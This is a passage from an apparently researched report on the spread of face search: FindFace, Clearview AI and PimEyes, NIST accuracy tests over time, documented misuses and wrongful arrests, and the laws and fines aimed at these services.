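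News reports put FindFace's accuracy at about 70%, again without a false alarm rate. NtechLab's success in the MegaFace challenge is better evidence of its ability. The firm had a model that could compete with anyone's, and VK had already assembled a gallery of named faces. FindFace was available a year before Facebook's engineer tried out his baseball cap.

People misused it almost at once. In April 2016 users of Dvach, a Russian message board, organised a campaign to find the VK profiles of women who had appeared in pornography or whom they accused of prostitution. The women had not given their names, but many had ordinary social media accounts with clear pictures of themselves.

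NtechLab closed the public search in September 2018, after a little over two and a half years, and concentrated on governments and businesses. Its software had run on Moscow's street cameras since 2017, and police in several Russian cities used it to detain more than 180 people during the 2018 football World Cup. When the public search closed, two other firms were already building searches that covered far more of the web.

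### How Clearview AI got its software and photographs

Clearview's technical founder, Hoan Ton-That, had no background in face recognition. He grew up in Australia, left college at 19 and moved to San Francisco in 2007, where he made Facebook quizzes and iPhone games. One of his later apps put Donald Trump's hair on people in photographs. At the 2016 Republican convention, he and his friend Charles Johnson, a far-right activist, wished for a way to tell which strangers to befriend and which were liberal infiltrators, Hill said in a talk at the University of Virginia's law school. In 2017, they and Richard Schwartz, a former aide to a New York mayor, founded SmartCheckr, which soon became Clearview.

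They first used the software to vet people who had bought tickets to a party celebrating Trump's inauguration, and turned away two whom they linked to anti-fascist groups. They described this success in a presentation offering Hungary's government a border control system. They said they had adapted it to recognise people connected with the financier George Soros, whose foundation supports human rights groups and whom Hungary's prime minister disliked.

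Boykis (2020) writes in *Why don't we get the news we need?* that Ton-That started by reading academic papers on artificial intelligence. Hill and Daily Maverick (2023) both report that the founders then used open-source software. Hill does not name the program they started with in her interviews, but several were available in 2017, including Carnegie Mellon's OpenFace, whose licence allowed commercial use.

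Clearview's Ton-That also requested a copy of MegaFace, the University of Washington's collection of Flickr faces, according to Exposing.ai, Adam Harvey's website investigating such collections. Harvey found that 69% of the photographs had licences that prohibited commercial use. Ekeland (2020), a lawyer for Clearview, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company had tested its software on MegaFace in late 2018, and that it picked out the right face from a million others 99.6% of the time.

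Ekeland called Clearview's neural network proprietary and wrote that it used "512-points on an image". He probably meant that it turns each face into an embedding of 512 numbers, as ArcFace and several other free models do. Clearview could therefore have started from open software, but because this length is common, it does not show which program the company used or how much the company modified it.

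Collecting the photographs took more initiative. Venmo, an American payment service, made users' profile pictures public and displayed real transactions on its home page. Ton-That wrote a program that kept collecting the pictures, with links to the users' profiles, and it gathered millions of faces, Hill told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Campaigners had complained for years that Venmo made payments public, but they worried about people reading the transactions and hardly thought about the faces. Clearview later copied pictures from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, YouTube and millions of other sites.

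Clearview's gallery held 2.8 billion images by October 2019 and about 3 billion when Hill revealed the company's existence. It reached 10 billion in 2021, 30 billion in 2023 and over 70 billion by 2026. These are the company's own figures, and they count images, so one person can be counted many times. A search for Hill returned around 160 photographs of her. Growth from 3 billion to 70 billion in about six years means roughly 30 million new images a day, less than half the 75 million a day that Clearview claimed at one point, according to Hill. During the war in Ukraine, Ton-That told The Record's *At war with facial recognition* that he hoped to have 100 billion images within a year.

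Clearview raised $8.4 million in its first round of funding, close to the $6.5 million that the US government spent on FERET in the 1990s.

### Free trials for the police

Before selling to the police, Clearview approached hotels, property companies and grocery stores, and gave the app to rich potential investors. One of them, the supermarket owner John Catsimatidis, saw his daughter in a restaurant with a man he did not know. He had a waiter photograph the couple, then used the app to identify the man. According to *Your Face Belongs to Us* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview named after Hill's book, Clearview turned to the police after a property company asked its head of security to vet the app and he introduced the founders to his former colleagues in the New York Police Department (NYPD).

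Police departments normally buy technology for their officers, but Clearview offered free trials directly to individual officers, who needed only an email address. A detective in Gainesville, Florida, heard about the app on a mailing list for financial crime investigators and signed up for 30 days. He had many unsolved cases with photographs from cash machines and bank counters that had produced no matches in Florida's own system. Clearview found one match after another, and he told Hill he would gladly be the company's spokesman.

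Comparing Clearview with Florida's state system involves both the software and the gallery of photographs it searches. Officers told Hill that Clearview's software was better at recognising people who wore hats or looked away from the camera. The state system also searched a much smaller gallery. Police had mostly relied on booking photographs (Fortune, 2020).

According to the company, the number of agencies that had used Clearview rose from more than 600 in January 2020 to over 2,400 that May. Biometric Update's *Central position in biometrics and privacy debate "an honor," Clearview AI CEO* gives the later figure. Both figures need some caution, because BuzzFeed News found at least two cases in which Clearview had implied that it was working with a police department when it had only sent a lead to a tip line. The NYPD said it had no institutional relationship with Clearview, but documents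 released in 2021 showed that it had signed a contract with the company and worked with it for years. A customer list stolen in early 2020 covered 2,200 organisations in 27 countries, many of them private companies, which contradicted Clearview's statements that it served only law enforcement.

The company won these users without an independent test. New face recognition companies had previously needed government tests to persuade police departments that their software worked. Ekeland told Congress that Clearview had not entered NIST's tests because doing so would have been expensive and required rewriting its code. He instead cited an October 2019 test in which a panel searched the company's gallery for 834 American legislators and reported 100% accuracy.

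Clearview presented this test as a repeat of one by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), but the ACLU had measured false matches. It had used Amazon's software to search for members of Congress among 25,000 police booking photographs, where the right answer was no match. Clearview's gallery of 2.8 billion web pictures must have contained many photographs of every legislator, so the panel mainly learned that the software rarely missed famous people with official portraits. In October 2021 Clearview did enter one of NIST's tests, the verification test, and ranked among the top ten of about 300 programs. That result shows that its model was very good, but not how often it returns a stranger from a gallery of billions.

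Because the search ran on Clearview's computers, the company could see what its customers were doing. When Hill asked officers to search for her face in 2019, Clearview received an alert, phoned them and told them not to talk to her. For a time it also blocked all results for her face. A company with this control can stop a stalker, but it can also protect itself or a friend. Ekeland wrote in a June 2020 letter that Clearview had withdrawn access from everyone outside law enforcement, but that potential investors could still try the app for a limited time.

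Clearview had weaker control over its own files. In April 2020 a security firm found a misconfigured server that exposed the company's source code, its apps, and keys to some of its online storage, according to IAPP's *Misconfigured server exposes Clearview AI’s internal data*. Ton-That said the server had exposed no personal information. Someone who stole only the code would still have had to collect the photographs.

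### Was the breakthrough ethical or technical?

Hill now calls Clearview's achievement "more of an ethical breakthrough than a technological breakthrough". She also calls it ethical arbitrage, meaning that the company profited by doing what others refused to do. In her January 2020 article, she had written that the system "goes far beyond anything ever constructed by the United States government" or the giants of Silicon Valley (quoted in Pixel Envy's *An Investigation Into Clearview AI, a Highly Accurate Facial Recognition Company*). She changed her mind while researching her book, when she learned what Google and Facebook had held back.

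The timing supports her view that building the search did not require a rare technical gift, because other small teams built one too. NtechLab launched FindFace a year before Clearview existed, and two Polish engineers launched a third service, PimEyes, in 2017. The privacy lawyer Al Gidari made the same point in Hill's article, saying "There is no monopoly on math" (reproduced in Stanford CIS's *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*).

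Her account understates how much the technology had changed since Google's decision. Schmidt's system had an even chance of naming someone who faced the camera. Clearview later identified Hill from the side, in the background of a street photograph, and even with her nose and mouth covered. In an interview with PBS, Ton-That credited the neural networks that had replaced measurements of the distance between the eyes. University and company researchers had made and published this technical breakthrough before Clearview started. Clearview still had to do some difficult engineering, particularly when its gallery passed a billion images, but by then it had a working product.

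The large companies' ethical restraint about launching face search did not extend to the photographs it relied on. Facebook and Venmo made profile pictures public, which supplied the pictures for a search that Facebook would not launch itself. In February 2020, Google, Facebook and Venmo sent Clearview letters demanding that it stop copying their pictures. Hill said in 2023 that none of them had sued and that, as far as she knew, Clearview had not deleted anything. A company that wanted to prevent face search could have done more by limiting who could see and copy its users' pictures.

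### PimEyes opens the search to anyone

Clearview eventually limited its service to government customers, partly because of a lawsuit, but PimEyes sells to anyone. Łukasz Kowalczyk and Denis Tatina launched it in Poland. In 2020 a shell company in the Seychelles bought the brand. In December 2021 Giorgi Gobronidze, a legal scholar from Georgia who had met the founders in Poland, said he had bought it through a company in Dubai. PimEyes had 12 employees in 2023.

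A visitor can upload a picture and see similar faces for free. For about $30 a month, a subscriber also gets links to the pages where the pictures appeared, which are usually more useful for finding a name. Hill's subscription allowed 25 searches a day, or about 750 a month, at four cents each. The site's rules permit customers to search only for themselves, but it had no technical means of enforcing this when Hill described it to the UVA audience.

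PimEyes let the public search about 2.5 billion photographs, nearly as many as Clearview's gallery, which had so impressed the Gainesville detective, held in October 2019. But PimEyes leaves out social media sites, where people are easiest to identify. Hill tried it on colleagues, with their consent. The site recognised one in a Covid mask, another in a hat and glasses, and a third in photographs including one of a crowd around the basketball player LeBron James. Hill ran only a few searches, and journalists' pictures are often online, so the results show what the site can do but not how often it succeeds.

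PimEyes lets people ask for their pictures to be removed from its results, and in October 2023 it began blocking searches for children's faces. Before the block, Hill had searched for her daughter, then five, and found a photograph she had forgotten was online. The opt-out helps only people who have heard of PimEyes, and they must make a similar request to every other service of its kind, such as FaceCheck.ID.

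### Search through a pair of glasses

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected PimEyes to a pair of Meta's camera glasses. When the glasses filmed a stranger, their software found matching pictures on the web, worked out a name and looked it up in a commercial directory of personal details. The software could return a home address and phone number while the person was still nearby. The students published a video as a warning but did not release their code.

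The students used PimEyes for the search rather than building their own face recognition, and the glasses added only a camera that people tend not to notice. Anyone with a phone and a subscription could already have got the same name a little more slowly. The students automated the steps between taking a photo and getting a name, which two people were able to do as a side project.

| Service | What its makers built | What they took or bought from others | Who could use it |
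|---|---|---|---|
| FindFace | A face recognition model that won a 2015 contest, and a search website | Names and photographs from VK | Anyone from 2016 to 2018, then governments and businesses |
| Clearview AI | A gallery of over 70 billion images, a fast way to search it and later versions of the model | Open-source software and photographs from millions of websites | At first investors, businesses and police, now mainly government agencies |
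| PimEyes | A gallery of about 2.5 billion photographs and a search website | Photographs from the open web | Anyone, at about $30 a month for links |
| The Harvard students' glasses | Software that connected existing services | Meta's glasses, PimEyes and a directory of personal details | Only the students |

Clearview had made its own version with money from the US Air Force and Army. It adapted its app to augmented reality glasses, which display information in front of the wearer's eyes. Hill tried them and could identify someone by looking at them and tapping a button. Clearview also offers its recognition software without the gallery to customers who have their own photographs.

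Meta, formerly Facebook, has also returned to an idea it once held back. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that the company was planning a feature, known internally as Name Tag, that would identify people through its glasses. A large company's restraint seems to last only as long as its managers think the product would cost more than it earned, and competitors' products can change their view.

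### Who gets identified

Women in pornography were among the first targets of PimEyes, as they had been with FindFace. When Hill first looked at the site, many of its results came from pornographic websites. One user told her that he had searched for performers' real names and then for pictures of his female Facebook friends. He found naked photographs of one friend on a group bicycle ride, learned that another had a hidden career in pornography, and found intimate pictures of a third that someone had posted without her consent. None of the pictures carried the women's names. He said he did nothing with what he learned, but someone else could have used it for blackmail.

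Governments have used face search against protesters. In Moscow, the day after people demonstrated against the war in Ukraine, police came to their homes with tickets for unlawful assembly, Hill told the UVA audience. Some officers also sold reports from the city's camera system over the messaging app Telegram. One activist bought the report on herself, which listed where cameras had recorded her over the previous month, including her home and workplace. In the United States, Miami police used Clearview to identify a woman at a protest over the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Police cited only "investigative means" in the arrest report, and her lawyer did not know about the search. Police in Oxford, Alabama, later searched for rioters from the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, using pictures that the FBI had published.

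Private businesses can do similar things with a much smaller gallery. Madison Square Garden, a New York events company, installed face recognition in 2018 to keep out people it considered dangerous. It later added lawyers from about 90 firms that were suing it, using portraits copied from the firms' websites. When Hill bought tickets to an ice hockey game and went with one of the banned lawyers, a guard stopped them within about a minute.

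At least two wrongful arrests have followed from Clearview matches since June 2020, when Ekeland wrote that nobody had identified "a single concrete, actual harm caused by Clearview". In November 2022, police near Atlanta arrested Randall Quran Reid, who was accused of buying designer handbags in Louisiana with a stolen card. He had never been to Louisiana. Clearview had matched him to a picture from a shop's camera, and detectives took his many Facebook friends in New Orleans as confirmation. He spent about a week in jail before his lawyers resolved the mistake. In March 2026, news outlets reported that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had arrested a Tennessee woman accused of bank fraud after a Clearview match and had her brought to North Dakota, which she had never visited. Evidence showed that she had been shopping in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

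No one can calculate an error rate from these cases, because police do not always tell defendants about a search. Clearview says police ran more than a million searches with its software in 2022 and twice as many in 2023. Defence lawyers have told Hill that there are more wrongful arrests than the public knows of. In Reid's case the detectives also made a mistake that the software makes more likely, because its results include social media profiles, and some of the personal details in them will fit the crime by chance.

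The same breadth has helped investigators solve serious crimes. A Department of Homeland Security officer had a picture of a man abusing a child but did not know who or where either of them was. Clearview found the man in the background of someone else's Instagram photograph, standing behind a company's counter at a bodybuilding convention in Las Vegas, and the company helped the officer find him. No gallery of booking photographs would have contained that picture. Defence lawyers in Florida used Clearview to locate a witness whose account led prosecutors to drop a vehicular homicide charge. In Ukraine, about 400 investigators have used it to build war crimes cases and identify the dead.

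### Immigration agents on both sides of the search

Johnson, one of Clearview's founders, had immigration in mind from the start. He told an acquaintance in late 2016 that the technology might "identify every illegal alien" in the country, HuffPost reported. In 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $9.2 million contract with Clearview. Customs and Border Protection signed a one-year contract for $225,000 in February 2026.

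In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that ICE officers also have a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that lets them photograph someone in the street and search government collections for a match. Because it searches the state's own collections, the app is closer to older face search systems than to Clearview. An officer with access to both can look for someone in official records and on the open web.

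The government has reportedly also used the technology against its critics. After the killing of Alex Pretti in January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security began two surveillance operations against groups that opposed its immigration policy. Undercover agents went to meetings in churches and schools and noted number plates, and the department used Clearview to compile files of photographs on activists.

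Some of those critics have used face search to identify ICE officers, many of whom wear masks during arrests. Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands, told Politico in August 2025 that he and a group of volunteers had named at least 20 masked officers. The volunteers used AI to generate the hidden part of an officer's face, then searched for matches with services such as PimEyes. This is less reliable than searching with a real photograph because the software has to invent the mouth and chin, so even a convincing picture can match someone who has never worked for ICE.

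## How many years each stage took

Bledsoe's team started building a face search system in 1964, but it took half a century for anyone to develop a method that worked well on everyday photographs. After Facebook published such a method, small firms took only two to three years to offer face search.

| Event | Date | Time since the row above | Time since DeepFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bledsoe, Chan and Bisson start building a face search system | 1964 | – | – |
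| Turk and Pentland publish eigenfaces | 1991 | 27 years | – |
| The first vendor test compares systems on sale | 2000 | 9 years | – |
| Facebook's researchers post the DeepFace paper | March 2014 | 14 years | – |
| DeepID slightly beats DeepFace's score | June 2014 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Models about as accurate as DeepFace become free to download | October 2015 | 16 months | 19 months |
| NtechLab opens FindFace to the public | February 2016 | 4 months | 23 months |
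| Users of a message board expose women with FindFace | April 2016 | 2 months | 25 months |
| PimEyes launches and Clearview's founders start their company | 2017 | About 1 year | About 3 years |
| ArcFace's developers release a model that beats FaceNet | January 2018 | Up to 1 year | 3 years 10 months |
| At least 28 developers beat the best search program of 2013 | June 2018 | 5 months | 4 years 3 months |
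| Clearview appears in NIST's search test | November 2021 | 3 years 5 months | 7 years 8 months |

A small firm turned the new method into a product in 23 months, counting from DeepFace to FindFace. That interval doesn't measure how long it took to match a given level of search accuracy, because DeepFace's score came from comparing pairs of photographs. NIST's search tests are better for measuring that, since every program searches the same gallery and NIST measures both misses and false alarms.

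### The 2018 test

In February and June 2018, Grother and colleagues tested 127 programs from 45 developers on galleries of up to 12 million people. The number of developers is slightly uncertain, because elsewhere in the report they count 39 companies and one university, and NIST (2019) puts the total at 41 in an update.

They also repeated a test from October 2013 exactly, searching for police booking photographs in a gallery of 1.6 million people.

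| Type of miss | Best in October 2013 | Best in June 2018 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% (NEC) | 0.23% (Microsoft) | 18-fold |
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% (NEC) | 0.15% (Microsoft) | 19-fold |
| Right person missed when false alarms are limited to one search in 1,000 | 9.7% (NEC) | 1.6% (Yitu) | 6-fold |

The 18-fold improvement applies when a detective looks through the candidates. Automatic alarms improved only sixfold, because the right person often comes first but with a score too low to clear a strict threshold. Old or poor photographs lower the scores of true matches, and lookalikes make a higher threshold necessary. With a strict threshold and 12 million people in the gallery, the lowest miss rate that Grother and colleagues highlight is 10.7%, from SIAT, a research institute in Shenzhen, compared with 15.8% for Microsoft. So in 2018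 Microsoft led only where a person checks the results.

At least 28 developers, over 60% of the participants, had programs that beat NEC's best from 2013. NIST later raised the number to at least 30. The lag for this level of search accuracy was therefore at most four years and eight months. It was probably shorter for many of them, but the previous comparable results dated from 2013, so the tests don't show when each developer overtook NEC.

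Grother and colleagues concluded that there was "no commoditization of the technology". A commodity, like petrol, is much the same whoever sells it, but error rates for face recognition in a single scenario ranged from a few tenths of a percent to over 50%, depending on the software. *NIST Symposium*, a set of 2024 slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, still described the part of the software that produces embeddings as "not commoditized", since each developer has its own networks and trade secrets.

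This caution is consistent with the capability having spread widely. It matters a great deal to a police department that might buy one of the bad programs. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a small group needs only one good program, and by 2018 it could choose among dozens of developers or download a model.

### Who has passed the leader of 2018?

Microsoft led for a few months. In the next round, in autumn 2018, NEC failed to rank the right person first in 0.31% of searches among 12 million people, compared with Microsoft's 0.45% in June. Some of those misses came from wrong labels or unsuitable pictures, such as a face printed on a T-shirt. Excluding those misses, the rates were 0.13% for NEC and 0.27% for Microsoft.

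Accuracy at the strict setting took longer to improve. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports that programs from NEC and SenseTime of Hong Kong missed between 3% and 5% of people in a gallery of 12 million when false alarms were limited to one search in 1,000. Both clearly beat SIAT's 10.7%. The other leading programs all missed more than 8%, so some of them may not have beaten it.

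A chart in the same report suggests that at least eight developers had passed the 2018 leader within three years. It ranks 49 programs at a looser setting, with false alarms in one search in 100. A later version of Microsoft's program comes 11th, behind programs from NEC, SenseTime, Paravision, DeepGlint, XForward AI, VisionLabs, CyberLink and Rank One. The count is approximate because Microsoft's newer versions were not always better. The one it submitted in autumn 2018 ranked the right person first slightly less often than its June version.

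NtechLab, the maker of FindFace, ranked 33rd in that chart, just over five years after it won the MegaFace challenge. Imperial College London, where ArcFace's lead developer worked, ranked 27th. Imperial's rank is the chart's best indication of where an open model would place, though its program may differ from anything the public could download.

Clearview first appeared in the search test in November 2021. Its press release, *Consecutive NIST Tests Confirm Superiority of Clearview AI's Facial Recognition Platform*, gives a success rate of 99.85% in a gallery of 12 million booking photographs. Because NIST had by then removed many unsuitable pictures from the test, Clearview's 0.15% error rate should be compared with Microsoft's corrected 0.27%. If the company's figure is right, a firm founded in 2017 had passed the 2018 leader within three years and five months. According to Biometric Update's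 *Clearview joins leaders in NIST face biometrics accuracy testing*, its strongest results were in the setting where a person reviews the candidates, which is how police are supposed to use the product.

Rank One, a company in Denver, improved even more. Grother, Ngan and Watson show that its miss rate fell from 31% in 2018 to under 0.3% in 2023, with 1.6 million people in the gallery and false alarms in one search in 100. A customer who relied on the 2018 result would have overestimated the 2023 miss rate by a factor of more than 100.

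By March 2023 the test had received 341 programs from 93 developers, according to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*. In 2010 it had ten participants, three of them universities. But Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that just five developers (Idemia, CloudWalk, SenseTime, NEC and Paravision) held the top 12 places. Idemia, a French company, missed 0.12% of people in a gallery of 12 million. That was three fewer misses per 10,000 searches than the rate Clearview had announced more than a year earlier, a difference few users would notice.

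Newcomers continue to do well. Keyless joined the test on 5 February 2025, and by 18 March it ranked 11th at matching webcam pictures to a gallery of 1.6 million booking photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. The leaders say they are still improving too. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in every type of booking photograph search, and that it had cut its errors in matching border photographs to visa pictures by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

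Better software may not remove some of the remaining errors. Grother (2025), in *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*, reports that as an operator tightens the threshold, misses rise slowly and then sharply, because some pairs of different people score as high as true matches. Grother suspects that some of these pairs are twins. In the 2021 results, other apparent pairs were really one person whom the police had registered under two names, so the software was right to match them.

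The two best programs of 2021 reached that limit at about one false alarm in 400 searches. Each search covered a gallery of 12 million people, so the rate was about one false match per 5 billion comparisons. At that rate, searching 3 billion faces for someone who isn't in the gallery would return 0.6 wrong people on average. A program that was wrong once in a million comparisons would return 3,000. Faces from the web would produce more errors than booking photographs, and the calculation applies only to programs that compare the new face with each stored one separately. But by 2021 the best software was plausibly good enough for a gallery of Clearview's size.

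### What NIST's tests cannot show

NIST can test only the programs that developers send. In 2018 a number of companies and most university groups working on face recognition did not take part, and since 2019 a developer has had to do well in the verification test before entering the search test. A government's secret program might never appear. The number of developers past a given level is therefore a minimum. The dates are also late, since more than 600 agencies had used Clearview by January 2020, almost two years before NIST published a search result for it.

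A second limitation is that most of the headline results come from booking photographs. When Grother and colleagues added pictures from self-service kiosks for travellers in 2020, even the more accurate programs often missed over 20% of the people in them, mainly because faces were cut off at the edge or tilted down. The best programs also handled ageing better, making fewer errors with photographs taken 18 years apart than middling programs made with photographs taken four years apart.

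Newer software tolerates much larger differences between photos of the same person. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, compares two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. NEC's 2014 program failed to match them, giving a score that one in 500 pairs of strangers would also reach. Recent programs from Idemia and Paravision gave scores that fewer than one in 2 million pairs of strangers would reach. Grother also put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people. Current programs ranked it first when he searched with a full-profile photo taken ten years later, though they failed with at least one other picture. One man's photos are a small sample, but they are closer than booking photographs to what a stalker would have.

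An average false alarm rate can also hide large differences between groups. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (Grother, 2025) reports that one program raises false alarms for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. The gallery contained more than three times as many East Asian women, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

The tests also use the same gallery for every developer. Grother lists five conditions for a successful face search, and one is that the person is in the database. Suppose only half of the people someone wants to name are in the gallery, and the photographs are as good as NIST's. The best program of 2013 would rank the right person first for 48% of the people sought, and the best program of 2018 for 49.9%. Adding the missing half to the gallery would raise the 2013 program's figure to roughly 96%.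 For clear portraits, collecting more faces would have helped a private searcher far more than five years of progress in software. But the 2013 programs could not reliably match everyday photographs, however large the gallery.

### The slowest stage

Finding a method that worked on everyday photographs took far longer than any later stage. Governments had money, suspects to identify and large collections of portraits, but their researchers were trying to correct for lighting and pose with rules they designed themselves. The software that eventually worked learned from millions of varied photographs, which few organisations had before social networks and image search. It also needed computing power that did not exist in Bledsoe's time.

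NIST found that NEC reduced its misses by about 30% between 2010 and 2013, while the other developers reduced theirs by around 10%. At NEC's pace, the old approach might have taken about 24 years to produce the 18-fold improvement that developers achieved in less than five years, by June 2018.

Most of those fifty years were therefore a delay in invention. We can learn little from them about how long a frontier actor can keep a capability to itself, because no frontier actor is known to have had this one. The years after 2014 are more useful for that question. The longest wait in those years was for trained models. Sixteen months passed between DeepID and the first free models about as accurate as DeepFace, and a free model took up to 34 months to match FaceNet. Training photographs were the main shortage. A firm that could train its own model did not have to wait, and NtechLab opened FindFace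 only four months after the first downloads appeared.

Unwillingness to launch may have caused a longer delay, but that delay is harder to date. Schmidt said in May 2011 that Google had built face identification and withheld it. FindFace opened four years and nine months later, more than twice the interval from DeepFace to FindFace. Google's restraint cannot explain the whole gap, because its system worked only about half the time and small firms did not yet have the methods to do better. By the time they did, VK already had a gallery they could search.

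## Laws against face search and what they changed

When the public learned of Clearview in January 2020, the methods, models and photographs needed for a face search had already spread. Governments could still act when a company copied photographs of faces, when it sold searches and when a customer used the results. They have limited who can buy a search much more than whose face it can find.

### Collecting faces

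Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008, six years before DeepFace. A company must notify Illinois residents and get their written consent before it takes their fingerprints or scans their irises or faces. People can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. *In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, gives the damages as $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

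Facebook users sued under BIPA in 2015 over a feature that suggested names for the faces in their friends' photographs. The company settled for $650 million. In November 2021 it announced that it would shut the feature down everywhere and delete the face embeddings of more than a billion people. But it kept the photographs and the DeepFace software. One rented server processing 2,500 faces a second could recreate an embedding for each of a billion people in under five days, so the company could reverse the deletion whenever it wanted.

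The clearest evidence that BIPA changes behaviour is that some companies treat Illinois differently from other places. In December 2025 Amazon added a feature to its Ring doorbells that recognises familiar visitors, but it does not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, all of which restrict private face recognition. Hill reported that Madison Square Garden, which uses face recognition in New York to turn away lawyers who are suing it, does not do so at its theatre in Chicago.

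BIPA also applies to uses far less dangerous than naming strangers. On 30 September 2026 a judge refused to end a suit over Apple's Photos app, which sorts a user's own pictures by face, though the judge removed one of three groups of plaintiffs. According to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026), the judge held that face data counts as Apple's even when it is encrypted in the company's cloud.

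The European Union's AI Act targets face search more precisely. It prohibits AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but each member state had to name an authority to enforce it. Germany named the Federal Network Agency only in the summer of 2026, according to *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces") (Koever, 2026). By October, the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes and would not say whether it was investigating.

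PimEyes meanwhile offered German customers up to 75 searches a day for €32.90 a month, or about 1.5 euro cents a search for someone who uses them all, compared with four US cents under Hill's earlier subscription. The regulator could still decide that the ban does not cover PimEyes. A company might argue, for example, that the wording forbids building a gallery but not searching an existing one, though that argument would not help a service that keeps adding new pictures.

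Platforms had their own means of stopping the copying but hardly used them. Google, Facebook and Venmo told Clearview to stop in 2020 but, as far as Hill knew in 2023, never sued. They had some reason to hesitate, because a federal appeals court had ruled in 2019 that LinkedIn probably could not use an anti-hacking law to stop another company, hiQ, from copying public profiles. But in 2022 a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, so a platform could at least have tried suing for breach of contract.

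### Selling searches

The ACLU sued Clearview under BIPA in May 2020 on behalf of groups that included survivors of domestic violence, undocumented immigrants and sex workers. Two years later the company settled on the terms listed in the ACLU's *Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*. Clearview may never again give private companies or individuals access to its gallery anywhere in the United States, apart from narrow exceptions in BIPA. It also had to stop giving free trials to police officers without their employers' approval, a practice that had won it many of its first users. For five years it may not serve any state or local agency in Illinois, including the police. The court signed the order on 11 May 2022, so this ban should end in May 2027.

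By June 2020 Clearview said it had withdrawn access from almost everyone outside law enforcement, so the settlement mostly made an earlier change permanent. Without it, Clearview could have resumed selling to shops and banks once public attention faded. Hamilton writes that the company now sells only to federal and state agencies and their contractors.

Other plaintiffs wanted money, and Clearview had little. A million successful claims at $1,000 each would total $1 billion, more than four times the company's estimated value of $225 million in January 2024. A retired judge who mediated the talks said Clearview could not pay a judgment of even tens of millions of dollars. So the two sides agreed to give the people in the gallery a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million, with the option to demand 17% of its revenue over a limited period instead.

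All eight original class representatives rejected the deal, and the plaintiffs' lawyers replaced them. Two class members objected that the deal did nothing to stop Clearview from using the photographs and tied people's compensation to the growth of the business that had violated their privacy. A group of states supported them and asked for at least a nationwide right to opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

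In July 2026 the appeals court cancelled the approval of the settlement, but on the narrower ground that nobody had represented only the people who would receive the fewest shares. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of three other states five, and everyone else one. The court saw no inherent problem with paying in equity or leaving the business unchanged. Most states had no law clearly prohibiting what Clearview was doing, so the plaintiffs outside Illinois had little to bargain with.

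Lawyers who supported the deal told the court that investment and government contracts had "dried up during the litigation", according to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. They had an interest in showing that Clearview could not pay more. Investors had valued the company at $130 million in July 2021, and its estimated value still rose by about 70% over the next two and a half years of litigation, though the lawsuits may have slowed its growth.

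### Fines and deletion orders abroad

Regulators in other countries ruled against Clearview repeatedly.

| Country | Decision | Penalty or order | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | February 2021 | Three provinces later ordered deletion | Clearview had left in July 2020 and contested the orders |
| Australia | October 2021 | Stop collecting and delete | The regulator gave up further action in August 2024 |
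| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid in October 2025, according to noyb |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million and a deletion order | Still in the courts in October 2026 |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid in October 2025, according to noyb |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying | Unpaid in October 2025, according to noyb |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Unpaid in October 2025, according to noyb |

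The EU fines add up to €95.7 million. The Austrian privacy group noyb says that Clearview neither challenged nor obeyed these decisions, and that European authorities found no way to enforce them against an American company. Clearview has no EU office with a bank account they could seize. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could make Clearview's managers personally liable and expose them to arrest if they travel to Europe. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) describes the complaint as a test of whether prosecutors can succeed where fines have had little effect.

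There is little sign that Clearview deleted photographs either. By Clearview's own count, its gallery grew about sevenfold between 2021 and 2026. Australia's privacy commissioner dropped its case without establishing that the company had removed anyone. Austria's regulator imposed no fine and could order Clearview to erase only the data of the one person who had complained, according to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023).

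Regulators had more success with Clearview's customers, because a European police force that bought searches could not ignore its own regulator, while Clearview could go on copying Europeans' photographs from New York. In February 2021 Sweden fined its police authority 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview. Canada's privacy commissioner found that the national police had broken the law by using it. Clearview's stolen customer list from early 2020 covered 27 countries, but when the Dutch regulator fined the company in 2024, it said it had no customers in the EU.

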